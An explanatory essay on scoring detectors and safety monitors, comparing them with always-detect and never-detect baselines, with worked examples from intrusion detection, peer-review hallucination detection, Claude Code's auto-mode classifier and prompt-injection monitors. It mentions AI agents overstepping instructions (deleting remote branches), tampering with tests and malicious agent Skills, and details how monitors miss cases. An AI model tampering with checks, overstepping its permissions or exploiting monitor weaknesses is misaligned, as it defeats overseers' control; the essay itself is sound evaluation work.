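Expected cost is also a long-run average, so it suits a road authority that makes the same decision every winter night better than it suits someone facing a single disaster. Richardson partly addresses this by letting cautious users act at lower probabilities than their costs alone would justify. That works when the user bears the costs of both false alarms and misses. In a fraud investigation, false alarms harm the people accused and misses harm the victims of undetected fraud, so the investigator's tolerance for risk is a poor guide to the right cost ratio. A published limit on the false-alarm rate may be easier to defend there, since people who might be falsely accused can at least see their risk.

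## From the test set to live monitoring

Researchers usually put many more positives into a test set than a detector will meet in live use, because a fair sample of live cases might contain hardly any. Precision and F1 from such a test set don't carry over, since both depend on the base rate. If the detection rate t and the false-alarm rate f stay the same, Bayes' rule gives the precision at any other base rate π:

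precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to 100,000 transcripts, using the detector from the cost calculations (detection rate 0.80, false-alarm rate 0.05).

| Base rate π | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Always-detect's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 1,600 | 4,900 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 80 | 4,995 | 0.016 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

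In the last row, 98% of the alarms are false, even though the detector separates violations from clean transcripts as well as it does in the first row. Its alarms are still about 16 times as likely to be correct as random flags, which have a precision of 0.001.

Some papers give only the precision and the base rate. The reader can then use the ratio of correct to false alarms, which changes in proportion to the ratio of positives to negatives. A precision of 0.94 on a balanced set means about 16 correct alarms for each false one. At a base rate of 0.02, there are 49 negatives for every positive, so the ratio falls to 16 to 49, or about one correct alarm for every three false ones.

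A small uncertainty in the false-alarm rate creates a large uncertainty in live precision. A detector that raises no false alarms on 300 negatives could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%. With a detection rate of 0.80 and a base rate of 0.001, its precision could be from 7% to 100%.

### The base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's error rates while ignoring how rare the event is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied the idea to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site with 1,000,000 log records and two attempted intrusions a day. Each attempt leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.00002.

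| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing 30% of the intrusions barely changes the precision, while a higher false-alarm rate lowers it sharply. If the software examines the log in blocks of ten records, it makes 100,000 decisions a day, and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms against two intrusions. Axelsson concluded that one should measure false alarms against the number of intrusions expected, not the number of harmless events.

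When a detector raises no alarm in this setting, it is almost always correct. This doesn't show that the detector is good, because never-detect raises no alarms and is correct for 99.998% of records.

Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests and found that several systems had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. The best systems that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement, though he doubted that their results would hold in the field. He had assumed two intrusions a day, and he called for measurements to replace that figure.

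### When the detection and false-alarm rates change

The calculation above fails if live cases differ from the test cases in ways that change t or f. In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) studied detectors of software flaws on benchmarks in which 6% to 46% of functions were vulnerable. They then built a harder test from flaws in Linux and Chromium disclosed from May 2025 onward. It has 13,326 functions, of which 263 (2.0%) are vulnerable.

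Part of any fall in F1 between such sets comes from the lower base rate. Always-detect scores 0.63 at a base rate of 46% and 0.04 at 2%. But Lu and Lagaisse also found two failures that the base rate can't explain. Most models failed to detect the new flaws reliably, or to tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version.

Sometimes only one of the two rates changes. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which detectors missed more malware over time, while their accuracy on harmless apps stayed stable. A team that monitored only false alarms would not notice this, and might even see the drop in alerts as an improvement.

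The false-alarm rate can change too. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that use a language model's internal activity to predict whether an AI agent would follow instructions an attacker had planted in its tool results. The study set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate on one set of cases, but on the test cases the two main monitors had rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. When positives are rare, doubling the false-alarm rate roughly halves precision.

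The share of cases that a live monitor flags provides a check on its test-set results. A monitor with a detection rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 should flag at least 5% of cases, even if none contains a violation. If it flags 3%, at least one of those rates has changed. Software can also detect changes in the incoming cases. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), such a system caught 91.5% of the changes that the researchers introduced and raised an alarm on 5.6% of comparison streams without a change. The paper's stricter score counts a detection only if the system raises no alarm on the matching comparison stream, so a system that always raises an alarm scores zero.

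Neither check measures the new detection rate. Reviewers can measure precision by reading the flagged transcripts, but the missed violations are among the transcripts they don't read. With the monitor above and a base rate of 0.02, a reviewer would have to read about 230 unflagged transcripts to find one missed violation. The only alternative I see is to plant test violations in the stream.

### Hallucinations in 1,161 real peer reviews

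In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured both rates on natural cases. They studied how to detect hallucinations in peer reviews, meaning claims that the reviewed paper contradicts or doesn't support. For training and most of their testing, they had a language model insert false claims into real reviews. They also had two experts read 1,161 unaltered reviews from NeurIPS 2024 without seeing any detector's output. The experts found hallucinations in 20, a base rate of 1.7%.

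| Detector | Caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B, no fine-tuning | 19 | 337 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Always-detect (calculated) | 20 | 1,141 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Never-detect (calculated) | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

On reviews with inserted errors, the fine-tuned Qwen model had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.85. About half of those reviews were positive, so its false-alarm rate was about 13%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be 0.105 at a base rate of 1.7%. On real reviews, precision was lower still, at 0.074 (20 of 272), because the false-alarm rate rose to 22%. Most of the fall in precision came from the lower base rate, and the rest from a change in the detector's behaviour.

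Lin and colleagues treat recall as the main measure of detection here and recommend the fine-tuned model for screening. Always-detect also has perfect recall, so the reason to prefer the model is that it cuts the number of reviews to read from 1,161 to 272. The model catches three more hallucinations than Claude but raises 249 more false alarms, or 83 for each extra catch. At ten minutes per check, those 83 false alarms take about 14 hours to check.

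The counts show which choice is cheapest at each cost ratio:

| Cost ratio | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| below 0.18 | never-detect |
| 0.18 to 83 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| above 83 | fine-tuned Qwen3-32B |

With only 20 positives, the upper boundary could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 240. Always-detect never has the lowest total loss on these counts because the fine-tuned model also has no false negatives.

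I'd choose Claude for most of the errors in the paper's examples. One reviewer wrote "phi-3" where the paper used Phi-2, and another misquoted a threshold. Catching an invented flaw that would get a good paper rejected could well be worth 83 checks.

Lin and colleagues suggest that a person or a stronger model could make the final decision on the 272 flagged reviews. If Claude made that decision and judged the reviews as it had before, it would miss the same three hallucinations again, so a person would have to read the reviews to keep the extra catches.

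The researchers also ran a fine-tuned detector on 13,803 real reviews and checked 200 consecutive flags by hand. They confirmed 11, or 5.5%, close to the 7.4% above. Some false alarms came from reviewers accurately quoting an exaggerated claim in the paper under review.

### Setting an alarm budget

A team with limited time can start from the number of alarms that it can check.

1. Decide on that number, for example 50 alarms a day from 10,000 transcripts. If violations are rare, nearly all the alarms may be false, so the false-alarm rate must stay below about 0.5%.
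2. Run the detector on negatives that resemble live cases, and choose a threshold that keeps the rate below the limit, with a margin for sampling error.
3. Report the detection rate on positives at that threshold.

Flagging at random within this budget would catch 0.5% of the positives.

Research on detecting AI-written text adopted a version of this method in 2023 and 2024. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 detectors by setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 5% of human-written documents. It used a fixed rate because wrongly accusing a human author does a lot of harm. At that rate, the commercial detector Originality caught 85.0% of the AI-written texts that nobody had altered to evade detection, and LLMDet caught 35.0%. Some detectors couldn't be set to a rate as low as 5%. ZeroGPT's false-alarm rate never fell below 16.9% unless it stopped flagging altogether.

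Even a 5% false positive rate may be too high for accusing students. A detector with Originality's rates is right in 65% of its accusations if 10% of essays are AI-written, but in only 15% if 1% are.

The detection rate at a fixed budget also depends on which model generated the positives and with what settings. Binoculars, the second-best detector overall, caught every news article that GPT-4 generated at its most predictable setting, but 0.1% of those that another model, Mistral, generated with random word choice and a penalty for repetition. Flagging 5% of articles at random would have caught 50 times as many of the Mistral articles.

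Recent work on monitoring AI systems adds a margin for sampling error to the threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied monitors that score a model's output after each step and raise an alarm the first time the score looks unsafe. They count a false alarm once per complete output, however many steps it has. To keep the rate below a limit ε, the simplest method uses n safe outputs that played no part in training and chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

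(number of safe outputs flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 199 safe outputs and a 5% limit, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over many calibration sets, but a team with an unlucky set may exceed it. A stricter method gives, say, 95% confidence that the threshold in use meets the limit, but it causes more misses. The simple method needs at least 19 safe outputs for a 5% limit. Gao calculates that the stricter method needs at least 59 for 95% confidence, by the same reasoning that gave 299 negatives for a 1% limit.

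In the experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, both methods kept false alarms within their limits. The detection rate was close to 1 on one set of harmful outputs, for which the scoring model had been specially trained, and below 0.8 on another. The guarantee covers only false alarms, not precision, and it holds only if live cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If a monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, its alarms become less reliable as the monitored system improves. Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitors on mathematics answers by Mistral-7B, which was right 26% of the time, and by Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right 90% of the time. A monitor with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3 would be right in 90% of its alarms about Mistral but only 25% of those about Claude.

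An alarm budget can also expose a detector that ranks cases well but is useless at the false-alarm rates people can tolerate. One of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.92, yet at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 attacks. Another of his tests had only 23 independent negatives for calibration, too few to certify even a 10% limit, so the monitor raised no alarms. He was right not to report its false-alarm rate of zero as a success, because never-detect has the same rate.

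### How reviewers respond to false alarms

An alarm helps only if someone investigates it properly. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. He also mentions 1948 advice that burglars break in during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and more likely to ignore a real one. This is thin evidence about people who read AI transcripts, and the share of false alarms they can tolerate surely depends on how long each check takes and how much harm a miss does.

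The arithmetic is worrying even if reviewers stay patient. Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain violations and the team can read 100.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms | Violations found in 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.80 | 0.05 | 515 | about 3 |
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.005 | 62 | 12 |

The lenient threshold flags more violations, but reviewers who read a random 100 of its 515 alarms would find only a quarter as many. Reading the 100 most suspicious alarms instead would avoid most of this loss.

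Running a monitor in shadow mode, where it records its verdicts but takes no action, can reveal recurring false alarms before they annoy anyone. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes such a trial with a monitor for a working AI agent. On the first day, a rule meant to catch repetitive fabricated text flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. This false alarm would have recurred daily. The developers corrected the rule, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days.

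Never-detect would also have raised no alerts on those 26 days. The evidence that the corrected monitor could still catch anything came from a separate test, in which it caught all six planted problems and flagged none of the four clean cases.

### How a 1% false-alarm rate can flag 87% of clean runs

An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, and a monitor that checks each step has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the share of clean runs with at least one false alarm is

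1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the false-alarm rate per step and n is the number of steps. At 1% per step, a clean run of 200 steps has an 87% chance of a false alarm. To keep the rate per run at 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.026%, or 1 in 3,900.

Real errors are often not independent, as the star-rating field shows. Gao points out that without independence, a false-alarm rate of f per step over n steps only limits the rate per run to between f and n × f (or 1, if that is smaller). For 1% over 200 steps, the range is 1% to 100%. If all the false alarms fall in a few unusual kinds of run, people who do that kind of work see them constantly, while most users never see one. A study should therefore count false alarms on complete runs instead of calculating the rate per run from the rate per step.

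A useless monitor can look excellent if a paper reports its detection rate per run and its false-alarm rate per step. A monitor that flags 1% of steps at random raises at least one alarm in 87% of 200-step runs, whether or not they contain a violation. The paper could truthfully state that the monitor catches 87% of bad runs with 1% false alarms, even though its false-alarm rate per run is also 87%.

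The reference scores also have to match the unit that people act on. If an alarm stops a run, the study needs always-detect's and never-detect's scores for runs. If the alarm leads to an accusation against a user, the study needs their scores for users. In the tests by Lin and colleagues on inserted errors, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.71 for single sentences and 0.68 for complete reviews. About a third of the sentences and half of the reviews were positive, so always-detect scores about 0.50 on sentences and 0.67 on reviews. GPT-5.2 was therefore clearly useful for sentences but hardly better than always-detect for reviews, and it flagged about 73% of the clean reviews.

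### Anthropic's rates for Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent that normally asks its user before it takes a risky action. In auto mode, a classifier makes those approval decisions instead. Anthropic built the classifier to catch actions that the user didn't intend. Incidents in its log include an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote code branches. gu-log (2026) summarizes Anthropic's figures for the classifier's first stage and for the complete system.

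| Error | Test cases | First stage | Complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 10,000 tool calls from real traffic | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses | 52 real actions that overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

(No whole number of cases is 6.6% of 52, so that figure may be an average over several runs.)

The later checks evidently dismiss most of the first stage's false alarms, along with some correct ones. The false-alarm rate is based on many cases, but the 17% miss rate is based on nine misses out of 52, so its 95% interval runs from 9% to 30%.

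A tool call is one step, such as running a command. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call means that 55% of clean sessions with 200 calls have at least one false alarm. But the rate may not be per call. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the same 10,000 cases as requests, and if a request is a complete task, only 0.4% of clean tasks would have a false alarm.

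Precision depends on how often agents overstep. If they overstep in one call in 1,000, then with a detection rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about one block in six is justified.

besthub.dev also reports an outside stress test, in which Claude Code produced 253 actions on tasks such as cleaning up branches and restarting services. The testers varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Of 142 actions that should have been blocked, auto mode blocked 27, or 19.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones, or 19.8%. Blocking a fifth of the actions at random would have done as well. Its F1 was 0.28, against 0.72 for always-detect.

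Part of the reason is that auto mode lets some actions through without review, including edits inside the project folder, and 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier. The classifier did no better on the 160 actions it reviewed, blocking 30% of the bad ones and 32% of the acceptable ones. The test used deliberately awkward cases in four kinds of task, and another Claude model labelled them with some human checking. The result therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's figures for ordinary traffic, but someone whose work resembles the stress test can't rely on a false-alarm rate of 0.4%.

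Anthropic has since compared auto mode with manual review, which is what people do without it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) mentions a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, among other tests, and states that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. Manual review is a sensible baseline for most users, but a person who approves every request without reading it is equivalent to never-detect, and a careful reviewer would be harder to beat.

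Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the classifier blocked each acceptable call independently with a probability of 0.4%, the chance of it blocking any given three in a row would be about 1 in 16 million. If users see this happen during ordinary work, the classifier is probably repeating the same mistake, and the rate per call is a poor guide to how often it will interrupt them.

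## Laying out the results table

A good results table lets readers compare the detector with always-detect and never-detect on every reported score. Suppose researchers test a monitor that looks for coding agents tampering with the automatic tests that check their work. They sample 200 runs on hard tasks, and reviewers find tampering in 40. The researchers also try a simple rule that flags any run in which the agent edited a file with "test" in its name.

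| Detector | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 (95% interval) | J | Cost at ratio 5 | Cost at ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-detect | 40 | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 (0.26 to 0.41) | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Never-detect | 0 | 0 | 40 | 160 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| Filename rule | 36 | 64 | 4 | 96 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.51 (0.41 to 0.61) | 0.50 | 84 | 144 |
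| Monitor | 30 | 8 | 10 | 152 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.77 (0.65 to 0.86) | 0.70 | 58 | 208 |

J is recall minus the false-alarm rate. The costs are totals for the 200 runs, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 5 or 20. The F1 intervals use Lam and colleagues' method for small test sets.

Always-detect flags all 200 runs, including the 40 tampered ones, so its recall is 1, its precision is 0.2 and its F1 is 0.33. That F1 is the baseline for the others in the column. Never-detect's F1 is 0 on any sample, so it has no interval.

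The filename rule catches 36 of the 40 tampered runs, and the monitor catches 30. But honest agents often have to update tests too, and 64 of the rule's 100 alarms are false, compared with 8 of the monitor's 38. The monitor has the highest precision, F1 and J.

The best detector differs between the two cost columns. If a miss is as bad as 5 false alarms, the monitor has the lowest cost, at 58. If a miss is as bad as 20, the filename rule has the lowest cost, at 144, while the monitor's ten misses bring its cost to 208, which is higher than always-detect's. The rule becomes better than the monitor at a cost ratio of about 9, and always-detect becomes better than the rule at 24.

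These costs apply to a test set in which agents tampered in 20% of runs. Suppose the share in live use is 2% and the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Over 10,000 live runs, the monitor would have the lowest cost at both ratios, 740 at the lower and 1,490 at the higher. Never-detect would come second, at 1,000 and 4,000. A study that expects a different base rate in live use should also report the costs at that rate.

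### Choices to declare

The same verdicts can produce a different table if the researchers make different choices about scoring. A short note under the table can state them:

| Choice | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| Positive class | Runs with test tampering |
| Base rate | 20%, because the researchers used hard tasks, on which agents tamper more often; about 2% in live use |
| Unit | One complete run, with one run per task |
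| Threshold | A suspicion score of 0.6, chosen on 100 separate runs before the test |
| Invalid answers and abstentions | The monitor gave no usable verdict on 10 runs, 5 of them tampered; these count as unflagged, because the live system would let them through |
| Undefined precision | Printed as "undefined" and left out of any average |
| Cost ratios | 5 and 20, the lowest and highest estimates from the review team |

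Readers may take the base rate for a fact about the world unless they are told the reason for it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, collected 9,740 Agent Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an AI agent. Some Skills steal passwords or do other harm, and 77% of those in the benchmark are malicious. The share is this high because the researchers kept only 2,235 of 48,217 candidates for the harmless class, not because most Skills are malicious. They excluded the other candidates mostly because the evidence that those Skills were harmless was too weak. With this base rate, always-detect has an F1 of 0.87 on the full set.

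The same benchmark shows why a study should state its unit. Its sources held 8,414 records of malicious Skills but only 7,539 different texts, which belonged to 4,588 families of similarly structured texts. If the table counted records, a detector that recognises one widely copied Skill would get credit for every copy.

How a study treats invalid answers can change the score noticeably. In the invented study, counting the monitor's ten missing verdicts as unflagged gives an F1 of 0.77, counting them as flagged gives 0.80, and leaving those runs out gives 0.82. Leaving them out also lowers always-detect's F1 from 0.33 to 0.31, because the remaining 190 runs have a lower base rate.

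Ellington and colleagues had a similar problem when a language model built simple models for 36 scientific tasks. Of 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions. When these were left out, the simple models recovered an average of 85.7% of the published models' lead over a trivial predictor. Counting the failures as zero lowered the average to 79.6%, while the median stayed at 95.5%. The paper reports both results, which is best when neither way of handling failures is obviously right.

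A table should also distinguish undefined precision from a precision of zero. On Skills from Wang and colleagues' held-out test sources, a scanner called SkillSpector flagged three harmless Skills and no malicious ones. Its precision is 0 because all three flags were wrong. Never-detect flagged nothing, so its precision is undefined, and printing 0.000 for both would hide that difference.

### Studies with many datasets

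When a study uses several datasets, each one needs its own reference scores. Suppose a detector has the following results on two datasets:

| Dataset | Base rate | Detector's F1 | Always-detect's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The detector scores well above always-detect on average, but below it on dataset A. A reader whose own cases resemble A couldn't tell this from the bottom row. Readers also can't calculate always-detect's average F1 from the average base rate. The formula gives 0.60 at a base rate of 0.425, but the true average is 0.49.

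Guo and colleagues show such cases by reporting always-detect's F1 for each of their benchmarks of AI misbehaviour. On a test of flattery in answers, always-detect had an F1 of 0.901. Their detector scored lower at the standard threshold, whichever question they put to it.

*RiskCueBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can anticipate danger from the early part of a video, reports each type of risk separately, with no overall average, because the types differ in appearance and in how common positives are. It also compares every F1 with that of a classifier that always predicts danger, and several models score no higher than that classifier.

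Separate reference scores also allow stronger claims. *CHD-Bench* (2026) tests AI models on identifying heart defects from scans of several groups of patients. It compares them with a baseline that reports every defect in every patient and another that reports each defect at random, as often as it occurs in the group. Four general-purpose models beat both baselines in every group, which an average across groups could not have shown.

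Three others had a mean macro-F1 between 0.18 and 0.23, while a baseline that ignores the scan reaches 0.20. Most readers would recognise 0.20 as a poor score, but few would guess that a model can get it without using the scan. Four models built for medicine scored below the random baseline on average.

### What existing guidelines require

Researchers who follow the main guidelines can still leave out always-detect and never-detect. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to requiring them. It lists ten common mistakes and reports finding at least three in each of 30 papers from leading security conferences. One of the mistakes is an inappropriate baseline. The paper recommends comparing a new system with simple models and with methods that don't use machine learning, but it doesn't name detectors that give every case the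 same answer.

The advice in "Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" would lead a researcher to include the filename rule, and the paper shows why such a row matters. On a public dataset of software flaws, a simple linear classifier did better than VulDeePecker, a neural network designed for the task. Always-detect would not have exposed that weakness, since its F1 on the dataset is only 0.42.

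Arp and colleagues also warn against tuning thresholds on test data and ignoring the base rate. They recommend precision and recall for rare events, but prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient when positives are more common in the test set than in real use. The invented study has such a test set, which is a good reason to report a score like J beside F1.

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) gives a 73-expert consortium's advice on choosing scores for medical and biological image analysis. It recommends several complementary scores with confidence intervals, and its method takes into account how common each class is in the test set and in the target population. The main text doesn't require a trivial baseline or any other comparison detector. But it recommends expected cost and net benefit, and researchers who use these in the usual way will compare their detector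 with treating everyone and treating no one.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for studies of models that predict medical outcomes. Under the checklist, studies should report the number of people with and without the outcome, the reasons for choosing each score, how missing data were handled, and confidence intervals. It does not require a baseline, trivial or otherwise, and Collins and colleagues say that it does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. A reader can still calculate the scores for always-detect and never-detect from the class sizes.

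The accompanying checklist for abstracts also lists the numbers of participants and outcome events as items to report. These are especially useful in the abstract because many people read nothing else, and an F1 of 0.88 means little without the base rate.

The main checklist includes an item on how researchers chose the threshold, but only for studies that develop a model. Researchers who test somebody else's detector could follow every applicable item without reporting where the threshold came from.

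### Readers can calculate the scores themselves

For an ordinary F1 on a single test set, the base rate determines the always-detect and never-detect rows, so they add no new information and a sentence can replace them. *M-ArtAgent* (2026), for example, tests a system for judging whether one artist influenced another, using equal numbers of positives and negatives. It states that always answering yes would give an F1 of 66.7% and a macro-F1 of 33.3%.

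It then adds that a method that can't beat these scores isn't really distinguishing the classes. That is fair for balanced accuracy but too strict for F1, because a useful but selective detector can have a lower F1 than always-detect.

If a table gives only the base rate, readers have to calculate the always-detect F1 themselves. *Window Size Matters* (2026), a study of software that detects speech in noisy recordings, recommends stating the share of speech beside F1. That share is 0.745 in its data, and always answering "speech" gives an F1 of 0.854. A reader who knew the share but not the formula might well think that an F1 of 0.85 was a clear improvement on 0.745.

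The study also reports the difference between each detector's F1 and always-detect's. The best detector it discusses, TEN, scores 0.913, only 0.059 above always-detect. But the largest possible lead on this data is 0.146, so TEN achieved about 40% of the possible improvement. This is easier to see when the table gives both F1 scores than when it gives only the difference.

Readers need more than the base rate when the scoring is more complicated. If the score is an average over labels, they need the base rate of every label. If detectors skip different cases, readers need the class sizes for each detector. If the study uses point adjustment, they need the lengths of the anomalous segments and may have to run a simulation to find the best random score.

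It is much easier for the researchers to run the trivial detectors through their own scoring program, as *CHD-Bench* did. This also tests the program. In the invented study, always-detect should have an F1 of 0.333. If the program reports 0.167, it is averaging the F1 scores of the two classes. If it reports 0.067, it is weighting that average by class size. If it reports 0, it has probably treated honest runs as the positive class.

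### Are the trivial detectors straw men?

Nobody would install always-detect as a monitor, and beating it sometimes means little. At a base rate of 2%, its F1 is 0.04, so it would be fair to criticize a paper for presenting a higher score as an achievement. The solution is to add a stronger comparison, like the filename rule, and keep the trivial rows as the zero point.

Ellington and colleagues compare published models on 36 tasks with two kinds of baseline, a trivial predictor and simple models. The typical simple model did at least as well as the published one on 12 of the 36 tasks. All 36 published models would have looked successful if they had been compared only with the trivial predictor.

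A simple baseline can't replace the trivial rows, however, because it may be no better than guessing. In *Window Size Matters*, the signal-energy baseline scores between 0.854 and 0.856, while always-detect scores 0.854. Without the always-detect score, TEN's lead over this baseline would look like a lead over a working detector.

Wang and colleagues tried a similar baseline, which ignored the words in a Skill and used only five features of its format, such as its length and number of headings. Its macro-F1 on a random test split was 0.486. That is above always-detect's 0.435, but random flagging at the base rate averages 0.5, so the score doesn't show that format helps identify malicious Skills.

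### Saving space without losing the comparison

Always-detect and never-detect add only two rows to a table with four detectors. In the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, those rows would have changed how readers judge the scanners. Wang and colleagues rank detectors by macro-F1 partly because always-detect gets a misleadingly high F1 for malicious Skills, but they report trivial detectors only in an appendix. The table below adds them, with scores calculated from the 839 malicious and 545 harmless Skills in the test set.

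| Detector | Malicious Skills caught | Harmless Skills flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned text classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% | 0.665 |
| Random flagging at the base rate | 60.6% | 60.6% | 0.50 |
| Always-detect | 100% | 100% | 0.377 |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% | 0.349 |
| Cisco scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.308 |
| Never-detect | 0% | 0% | 0.283 |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% | 0.281 |

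All three scanners have a lower macro-F1 than always-detect, and SkillSpector's is also slightly lower than never-detect's. SkillFortify has the highest macro-F1 of the three, but it flags harmless Skills about twice as often as malicious ones. The Cisco scanner's detection rate is higher than its false-alarm rate, but it detects almost no malicious Skills.

A large leaderboard can save space in other ways. If each dataset has its own row, always-detect needs only one extra column, as in the table by Guo and colleagues. If the table includes F1 but not accuracy or cost, it can leave out never-detect, because never-detect's F1 is always 0.

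Researchers can omit the always-detect and never-detect rows from a table that gives all four counts for a single test set, if the caption gives always-detect's F1. They should include both rows when the table gives F1 or accuracy without the counts, when it averages over datasets or labels, when the scoring rule gives extra credit for lucky guesses, or when detectors skip different cases. An abstract has no room for a table, but it can state that the monitor's F1 was 0.77 and that flagging every run would have scored 0.33.
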